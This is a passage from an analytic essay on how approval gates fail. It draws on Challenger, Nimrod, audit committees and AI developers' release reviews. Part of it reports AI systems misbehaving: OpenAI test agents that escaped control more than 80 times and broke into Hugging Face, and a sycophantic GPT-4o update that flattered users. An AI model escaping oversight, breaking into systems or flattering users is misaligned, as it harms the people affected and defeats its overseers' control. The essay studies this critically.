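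OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems badly placed by this standard, because its members answer to a chief executive who they know usually wants to release the model. Anthropic's outside reviewers are a less familiar audience for its executives, but they comment on a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. The research suggests that by then the executives are more likely to defend their decision than to reconsider it. However, they know in advance that a review may follow, which could make them more careful when deciding.

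A larger experiment casts doubt on the usual advice to judge people by their process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, recruited 1,850 volunteers to forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile, over ten months. They randomly made some forecasters accountable for accuracy, some for the quality of their reasoning, and some for both. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the average error of each group's combined forecasts was 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.33 for the reasoning group and 0.30 for the group accountable for both.

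Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on process stick to standard methods, while people judged on results experiment until they find something that works. But the forecasters judged on process wrote explanations that were more useful to others. Forecasters with no accountability had an error of 0.41, but they matched the other groups less closely, so that comparison is weaker.

The forecasters judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month. AI reviewers, who rarely see an unsound model, would get far less feedback and would seldom learn that a refusal had been a mistake. It could be fair to judge release reviewers by results if someone ran enough seeded tests, but without them a reviewer's record would depend mostly on luck.

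### Whether approval protects the applicant

Approval can also change the applicant's behaviour if it protects the applicant from lawsuits. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $2.5 million in losses on average, so an applicant who would have to pay for the accident will take it. An applicant protected by approval saves $1 million by leaving it out, unless the reviewer insists on it. A rubber-stamp reviewer won't insist, so the approval doubles the chance of an accident.

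American law on medical products offers this protection only in some cases. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a high-risk device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved after a full review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed suits over a device that the agency had cleared through a quicker review as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on an average full review and 20 on a quick one. The judges relied on the wording of the law and did not set a minimum number of hours. Still, the result makes sense, because the protection applies only when the review is deep enough to replace some of the caution that the protection removes.

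Even a thorough review doesn't always protect the applicant from liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker, although the FDA had approved the label.

No American or European agency approves AI models before release, so developers have no comparable legal protection. A company's own approval doesn't protect it from lawsuits by people its model harms, though a careful review might help it show that it acted reasonably. The review's documents could also hurt its case, because a written explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable shows that the company knew about the risk.

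Inside the company, approval can move blame from one person to another without making the model any safer. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, committees and suitable experts. OpenAI's directors could say they relied on management, the chief executive could point to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the group could answer that it only gives advice, and all three might be telling the truth.

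Directors may also have to answer for an AI system that no longer does what they approved. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that an update or a new use may change the system while the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation. Erpenbach calls a clean process "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it" and recommends reopening approval after material changes.

### What AI companies and their staff risk

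The main laws on advanced models penalise companies mostly for failures of disclosure and procedure.

| Law | What it penalises | Maximum fine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The developer |
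| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaking the Act's duties, withholding information or access, defying an order to restrict or withdraw a model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company that provides the model |

The American fines are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a single fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about a release date. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, enough for executives to take seriously.

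California's law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can break its framework only if the framework commits it to something definite. OpenAI's promise to deploy a High model only once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk leaves the company much room to argue that it complied. New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the quality of the decision to release, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the rule.

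Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed California's act but sought to strengthen it after the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

Liability for outcomes comes mainly from older law. People injured by a model can sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly cover software and don't require an injured person to prove carelessness. Such claims depend on whether a model did harm, and they could eventually cost a developer far more than the American fines.

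Individual reviewers face much less liability than their companies. The fines in the three laws in the table apply to companies, and OpenAI assigns responsibility for compliance to two of its companies rather than to named people. California also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur while doing their jobs, so a member of the Safety Advisory Group who approved a harmful model in good faith would probably pay nothing. The law is stricter on individuals in financial reporting, where a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or twenty if the certification is wilful.

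Delaware's duty of oversight might apply to some directors and officers of AI developers. OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe the duty too, within their own areas of responsibility. Model safety seems at least as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Blue Bell had nothing like OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's regular Risk Reports to its board, so shareholders of either AI company would probably have to show that directors or officers had consciously ignored a warning. Any damages would go to the company, because the duty protects the corporation and its shareholders. Outsiders harmed by a model would need another kind of claim.

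### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also includes 100 unnamed defendants, as complaints often do, so that people or companies can be added later. Its cover lists claims under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

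Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models with their protections removed, in an environment it knew they could exploit. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its monitoring.

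The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

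OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July. He cited technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. His point about other laboratories may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weaker defence of the tests themselves, because American courts have long accepted in negligence cases that a whole industry can be careless.

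Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and a related one, counting each misleading marketing communication as a violation.

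The alleged harm occurred during testing, before any release gate. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to review experiments as carefully as releases. The judge would first have to decide whether testing a model can be a public nuisance, an old legal category for interference with rights that a community shares. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker.

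Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, and its Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among the legal grounds, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate suits against the company in October. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

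No court appears to have decided any of these cases on the merits. Courts also don't seem to have ruled on what counts as breaking a developer's own safety framework, or on whether an internal committee's approval is evidence of reasonable care. Florida's case against Altman comes closest to testing personal liability, but it concerns a founder and chief executive whom the state accuses of recklessness. A safety reviewer who signed off in good faith after reviewing the evidence too briefly would be much harder to hold liable.

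## Late reviews and unspoken doubts

Reviewers who have enough time, good information and nothing to fear may still get a proposal too late to refuse it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $150 million, but will also cause $300 million of damage if it is unsound. Before the company has spent anything, a reviewer who wants the best outcome should approve the project only if the chance p that it is unsound is below about 17 percent, because 150 − 300p must exceed 100. Once the company has spent $90 million, refusing saves only the last $10 million, so the cut-off rises to about 47 percent. If cancelling would also cost $40 million in refunds and penalties, the cut-off rises to 60 percent.

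This reviewer is reasoning correctly. The $90 million is gone whatever she decides, so a doubt that should have stopped the project in its first month may not be enough to stop it in its last. But real people often spend more on a project because they have already spent a lot on it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide $20 million of research money between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier backed one part, and then seen it do badly, gave it about $13 million. Students who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million.

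An AI model reaches its release gate after the company has paid to train it, and sometimes after customers have heard about it. The reviewers may have only days to test it. They can ask for a delay, which usually costs much less than cancelling, and OpenAI held Astra back for some weeks. Acting on an earlier review would cost less, but the reviewers would have no finished model to examine.

### The Challenger launch decision

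On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing in Florida, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching unless the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

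NASA had already postponed the flight several times. On a conference call, George Hardy of its Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

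One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the accident that his side had to "prove beyond a shadow of doubt that it was not safe" to launch. In a normal launch review, he said, the burden was to prove that it was safe.

The burden of proof mattered because neither side could prove its case that night. The engineers' charts showed that gas had leaked past the rings on the coldest flight, but also on one at 75°F, so NASA's managers could reply that temperature made no clear difference. The commission later looked at all the earlier flights with usable data, including the undamaged ones. It found heat damage to the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the seven damaged flights would have included all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times. Nobody made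 this comparison on the call. If Thiokol had still needed to show that the launch was safe, the inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argues that the managers weren't knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Engineers had originally designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, it did. They investigated, worked out how much more damage a ring could take, and judged the joint an acceptable risk. Later flights brought worse damage, and reviewers started each time from the previous review's conclusion. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In 1985, after gas burned through one ring, Marshall imposed a formal bar on further launches, which Mulloy waived for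 one flight after another.

By January 1986 the engineers were objecting to a joint that their company had repeatedly approved. Vaughan also points out that Marshall's managers routinely cross-examined contractors, and that they held Thiokol's objection to the standard of evidence they expected in a case for flying. This account is fairer to the managers than the usual one. But demanding hard numbers from the people who want to wait, rather than from the people who want to fly, makes a launch more likely.

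When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At least one engineer at Marshall, Ben Powers, had told his supervisor he agreed with the original objection, but he didn't speak up on the call. Thiokol's engineers, listening in Utah, had no way of knowing they had support inside NASA.

### Directors who vote no

Most organisations keep no record of who objected to a proposal, but listed companies in South Korea must publish how each outside director voted on each one. The preliminary paper *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017) covers 136,071 of these votes on 43,622 proposals at large companies between 2001 and 2014.

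The directors voted against fewer than 1 percent of proposals, and boards rejected, deferred or changed only about 1 percent. But when at least one director dissented, boards did so 73 percent of the time. One vote can't defeat a proposal, because approval normally takes a majority of the directors present. Perhaps several directors tended to object together, or managers preferred to amend a proposal rather than pass it with a split board. Directors may also have formally voted no only after the discussion had made it clear that the proposal would fail.

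In China, 92 percent of proposals with a dissenting vote passed anyway, according to a study by Jiang, Wan and Zhao that Kim and Oh cite. Independent directors had fewer votes there, making up about 35 percent of those boards, compared with 53 percent of the Korean ones. Jiang and colleagues think Chinese directors dissent mainly to warn investors and regulators. Public dissent can serve that purpose even when the proposal passes.

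The evidence on what happens to dissenters is mixed. Kim and Oh found that Korean directors who dissented were less likely than others to leave the board the following year. However, when they allowed the effect to vary with the board's diversity in age, experience and other respects, dissenters on the least diverse boards were more likely to leave. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese dissenters eventually gained more directorships elsewhere and faced a lower risk of official sanctions. Ma and Khanna, who also studied Chinese boards, found that dissent clustered in the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left.

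The timing Ma and Khanna found suggests some directors wait to dissent until they have little to lose. If so, studies of dissenters' careers will make dissent look safer than it is, because the directors with the most to fear never voted no and so aren't counted as dissenters.

Whether a director dissents seems to depend on colleagues as well as character. Kim and Oh scored boards from 0 to 5 for variety in age, length of service, industry experience, nationality and gender. One extra point was associated with a 0.76 percentage point rise in a director's chance of dissenting, which nearly doubles the average of 0.81 percent. The link with overall variety held when they compared the same director's votes under different conditions. But we can't conclude that the extra objections were good ones. Companies whose boards had stopped or changed a proposal had steadier share prices, but were on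 average no more profitable or valuable.

### Why extra signatures can weaken a check

An organisation that adds reviewers in the hope that somebody will speak up may make each reviewer less likely to do so. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested how people respond when others could act instead. Each student in their experiment sat alone in a room and heard, over an intercom, another student apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

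If five people each act with a probability of 31 percent, independently, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.69⁵). Five listeners together would therefore have been about as likely to help as one who knew that nobody else could. A reviewer can just as easily assume that a colleague has checked the part she skipped, even though reviewing a file is calmer than hearing a seizure.

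The political scientist Scott Sagan argued similarly in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may not make nuclear sites safer. An additional guard might turn out to be the thief. Guards may also pay less attention when they know others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. The shuttle's joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed, and NASA's managers took some comfort from it. But more than three years before the accident, NASA had stopped treating the second ring as a reliable backup in its own records.

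Suppose a lone reviewer catches 80 percent of flaws. If a company adds a second and each relaxes enough to catch only half, the pair will catch 75 percent, even if their misses are independent. To improve on the lone reviewer, each must catch more than 55 percent. Additional reviewers may well manage that, particularly if each is responsible for a different part of the file. But a company can't tell from the number of signatures alone whether its reviewers are still reading what they sign.

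### Outside approval of software changes

Some companies require a committee outside the development team to approve every change to their running software. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2018), using more than 23,000 survey responses gathered over four years. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet no smaller share of their changes failed. The three concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process at all, and recommended that programmers review one another's work instead. Forsgren and other colleagues reported in 2019 that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

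One plausible reason is that a slow gate makes people save up their changes. If each change has a 2 percent chance of breaking something, a team that releases 20 together after a weekly meeting has a 33 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰), and then has to work out which change caused it. A team that releases them one at a time will cause as many failures on average, but it will know at once which change to undo. Committee members may also know less about the code than the people who wrote it.

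The survey can't establish that approval boards caused the delays. Volunteers described their own teams, largely from memory, and the researchers had no random sample of companies. A bank with old and fragile software is more likely both to have an approval board and to release slowly. If boards tend to oversee the riskiest systems, an equal failure rate could mean that they help. The survey also counted failures without measuring their severity, so it would miss the benefit of a board that let small faults through but stopped a disaster.

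The finding applies best to mistakes that a team can undo within hours. A company can undo many updates to an AI model that quickly if it runs the model on its own computers. It can't undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded, and undoing an update doesn't reverse what the model did in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

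The update had gone through several kinds of review. Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

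OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this flaw because it measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. That preference had probably helped to cause the flaw. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was open to the same bias.

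OpenAI released a sycophantic model even though its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

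As at Thiokol, the doubters had only an impression, while other people were reassured by measurements. But the testers' objection was much vaguer than the engineers', and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that any tester asked to stop the launch. If a company dropped every update with an odd tone, it would release very little. It would have been more sensible to ask the testers what felt wrong and spend a few days looking for it.

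OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a brief mistake could reach many of them.

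Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

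These are sensible changes, and the most important is that a tester's judgement can now count against good numbers. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides when they object and the numbers are good. An executive may still cite the numbers to overrule a tester who has only a vague doubt. In 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra that can block a model from internal use. That is easier to enforce, but it covers only problems that somebody has thought to test for.

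### Harm before the release gate

OpenAI has acknowledged that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation. This was before any decision about release, so even a perfect release reviewer would have made no difference.

Holding the release meeting earlier wouldn't solve this problem, because release reviewers get much of their evidence from evaluations, which have to come first. An evaluation that is itself dangerous needs its own approval gate. Research on people already works this way, since an ethics board must approve an experiment before it starts. California's suit over the break-in also concerns how OpenAI ran its tests.

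OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed for earlier checks. If the company forecast that a model might pose a severe risk during development, it would choose a point before release to apply the framework. It would also start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Both steps depended on the company foreseeing the danger, which it failed to do in July.

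OpenAI has since added earlier controls, but Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. Staff who have to accept that overhead on every experiment may come to resent it, especially if years pass without another break-in.

Anthropic has tried to avoid a late decision by acting on a forecast. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's filings to investors changed within about two weeks. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress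 and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones.

Acting on forecasts makes sense because benchmarks can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, nearly four months before the announcement. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

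### When a competitor moves first

A rival's release gives a company another reason to think it is too late to stop. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards, within limits, if the rival's are weaker, and Anthropic's policy allows it to cite rival models as part of its case for going ahead.

There is a good case for such clauses. If criminals can get help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on another model may inconvenience honest customers and prevent little crime. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that stops alone will lose its ability to do safety research. When it changed its policy, Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

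Amodei adds that a leading company can get its rivals to act more responsibly. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Flexible promises may also be more honest. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Readers could easily have mistaken those commitments for unbreakable ones. If a company says in advance when it will change its commitments, outsiders can at least plan for it.

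The argument about rivals is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal can switch from one company's model to another's, but a model that escapes its developer's control does harm whatever other companies are doing. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, would have been just as harmful however careless other companies were. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6 percent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8 percent, so stopping removes almost all of that developer's 2 percent risk.

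Even for misuse, a clause like OpenAI's could spread. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the competitor, but if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all drop to just above the level of the laxest company. One reckless release would then weaken safeguards across the industry, even though each company had followed its own rules. The requirement that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk should limit this if companies apply it strictly. But they will have to do so while a rival is winning customers, and while knowing much less about the rival's safeguards than about their own.

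Competition can also raise standards, but Anthropic's promise here is weaker. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong safety argument. Its November announcement may soon test that promise. Anthropic could probably argue that the promise doesn't apply because its rivals are close behind, but it has paused general releases anyway. The pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because no clause required the pause, Anthropic's executives can also decide when to end it.

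## When completing the documents replaces judging the risk

A rule requiring a pause may not be safer than a voluntary pause, which executives can end whenever they like. Safety rules mostly require people to produce something, such as a risk assessment or a signed form, because an inspector can check for it. An inspector can confirm in ten minutes that a file contains a list of hazards and three signatures, but finding out whether the list is right may take months and require somebody who understands the machine. Staff who don't have time both to complete the documents and to judge the risk will probably complete the documents, because the inspector will notice if they are missing.

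### Procedures kept for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might keep a procedure that does little. Investors, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments, plans and committees. An organisation that has them finds it easier to get money and permission to operate, whether or not they help with its work. But following every procedure to the letter would get in the way of that work, so managers let daily practice differ from the official procedures, which sociologists call decoupling. In schools, one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, officials check carefully that a teacher has the right certificate but seldom watch a lesson.

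In a 2001 study, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found decoupling in American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors usually welcome. They found that companies were more likely to leave the plans unused when executives had more power over the board.

Decoupling can be harmless. If head office wants a form that no doctor needs, patients lose nothing when doctors fill it in quickly and get back to treating them. But an approval gate exists to review proposals, so a committee that meets without judging the proposal has done nothing useful.

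The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Nobody can inspect everything a large organisation does, so auditors check its control system instead, for example by confirming that it has a complaints procedure and that somebody signs the log. Power called this the "control of control". A clean audit may mean only that a system for finding problems exists and leaves records. Power also warned that staff start to arrange their work around the records auditors want.

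Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, quotes what a former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people in London. The inspector said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Auditors seldom asked whether the railway's safety case was adequate.

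### What happens in audit committee meetings

Corporate audit committees are a good place to study decoupling, because companies listed in the United States must have one even if they see no use for it. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Mark Beasley, Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and Terry Neal interviewed 42 audit committee members about six areas of their work. Many members tried hard to monitor the company's financial reporting and did not want to serve on a committee that existed for show. Yet the researchers found evidence of both real monitoring and ceremony in all six areas.

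They considered two explanations of what an audit committee is for. One is that it protects shareholders from managers, in which case its members should do things that could change the accounts. The other is that it makes the company look respectable, in which case its members need only do what people expect of a proper committee.

Completing the documents and judging the risk can look alike from outside. A committee that asks the outside auditor whether the accounts are satisfactory, and accepts a simple "yes", has held the discussion that good practice calls for. If its members had also asked which estimates the auditor disputed, and what the profit would have been on the auditor's figures, the answers might have changed the accounts. The minutes could have the same wording in either case.

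*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* gives many examples of more substantive oversight, which was extensive and proactive, and of more ceremonial oversight, which was limited and reactive. Committees spent the most time on monitoring and on the company's general control environment, and the least on information and communication and on the controls over revenue.

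Revenue is a strange thing for committees to neglect, because a 2010 study of American accounting frauds by Beasley and the same three colleagues found that about 60 percent involved improperly recorded revenue. Committees might reasonably leave the details to the auditors, but then they rely on the auditors to have checked them.

Members with internal audit experience did more oversight, while certified public accountants did less. Accountants may need to ask fewer questions to understand the answers, or they may trust other accountants too readily. We can't tell which from this exploratory analysis.

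Interviews have a weakness here, since few people will admit that their own committee is a formality. But members had no reason to invent empty routines, so what they told Beasley and his colleagues about those routines counts for more than what they said about their good intentions.

Laura Spira interviewed people who attended audit committees in Britain in the 1990s, and argued that much of a committee's value to the company lay in showing outsiders that the company took governance seriously. In a 2006 paper on three Canadian companies, Yves Gendron and Jean Bédard found that people who attended the meetings drew confidence from the members' backgrounds and the ceremony of the meetings, as well as from the substance of the discussion. That confidence may be deserved, but people could feel just as confident after a meeting that had missed a fraud.

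Oversight can become ceremonial even when the people doing it are willing to do it properly. *Audit committee role* (2019) reports interviews with 33 people who attended the audit committees of listed companies in Tunisia. The committees lacked the means to do what the law required, so their work was likely to look symbolic however hard the members tried.

More expertise seems to help. Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters (2004) compared American companies that had to correct their published accounts in the 1990s with similar companies that did not. The companies with corrections were less likely to have a financial expert on their audit committee, and less likely to have a fully independent committee that met at least four times a year. This doesn't prove that the experts prevented errors, because well-run companies may find it easier to recruit experts.

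A later study suggests that expertise isn't enough. Patrick Badolato, Dain Donelson and Matthew Ege (2014) found less earnings manipulation where committee members had both financial expertise and high standing relative to the company's managers. An expert with little standing can recognise a doubtful figure, but the chief financial officer may find them easy to ignore.

### The Nimrod safety case

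On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had touched a pipe that could reach about 400°C, in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew could not get to.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, took four years to write the Nimrod's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it, according to Haddon-Cave, the lawyer and later judge who led the inquiry. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had no part in the work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

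BAE Systems delivered its work with 40 percent of the hazards still "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the danger of fire around the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

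By then, three organisations could have noticed the unfinished entries. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's full report, found that the ministry's team had not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without reading them at all. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

A reader could easily have found out that the safety case was unfinished. With 40 percent of the hazards open, checking five entries at random would have given about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one open hazard (1 − 0.6⁵). Judging whether H73 was dangerous would have required an engineer, but any reader could have seen that no one had made that judgment yet.

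The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to treat as normal, much as shuttle engineers had grown used to damaged O-rings. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, its safety case looks like paperwork to finish.

The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The inquiry also named and criticised ten people from the three organisations, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the exact source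 of the fuel, but it doesn't explain why 40 percent of the hazards were still open.

The safety case mattered because it was the best opportunity to find the danger in time, though poor paperwork did not start the fire. The inquiry also blamed the original design and later modifications, and it described an ageing fleet that flew more while the ministry reorganised and cut its budget.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote enormous files, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process, and the finished document sat unused on a shelf.

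Even so, he calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short and write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. BAE Systems was the outsider here, and the RAF's own crews had the useful knowledge. That is a reason for insiders to write the safety case, but the case still needs independent reviewers who read it and are free to reject it.

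### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper that asking engineers to show that a system is safe leads them to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it affects honest people too. Leveson would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm. She also complained that there was little evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer.

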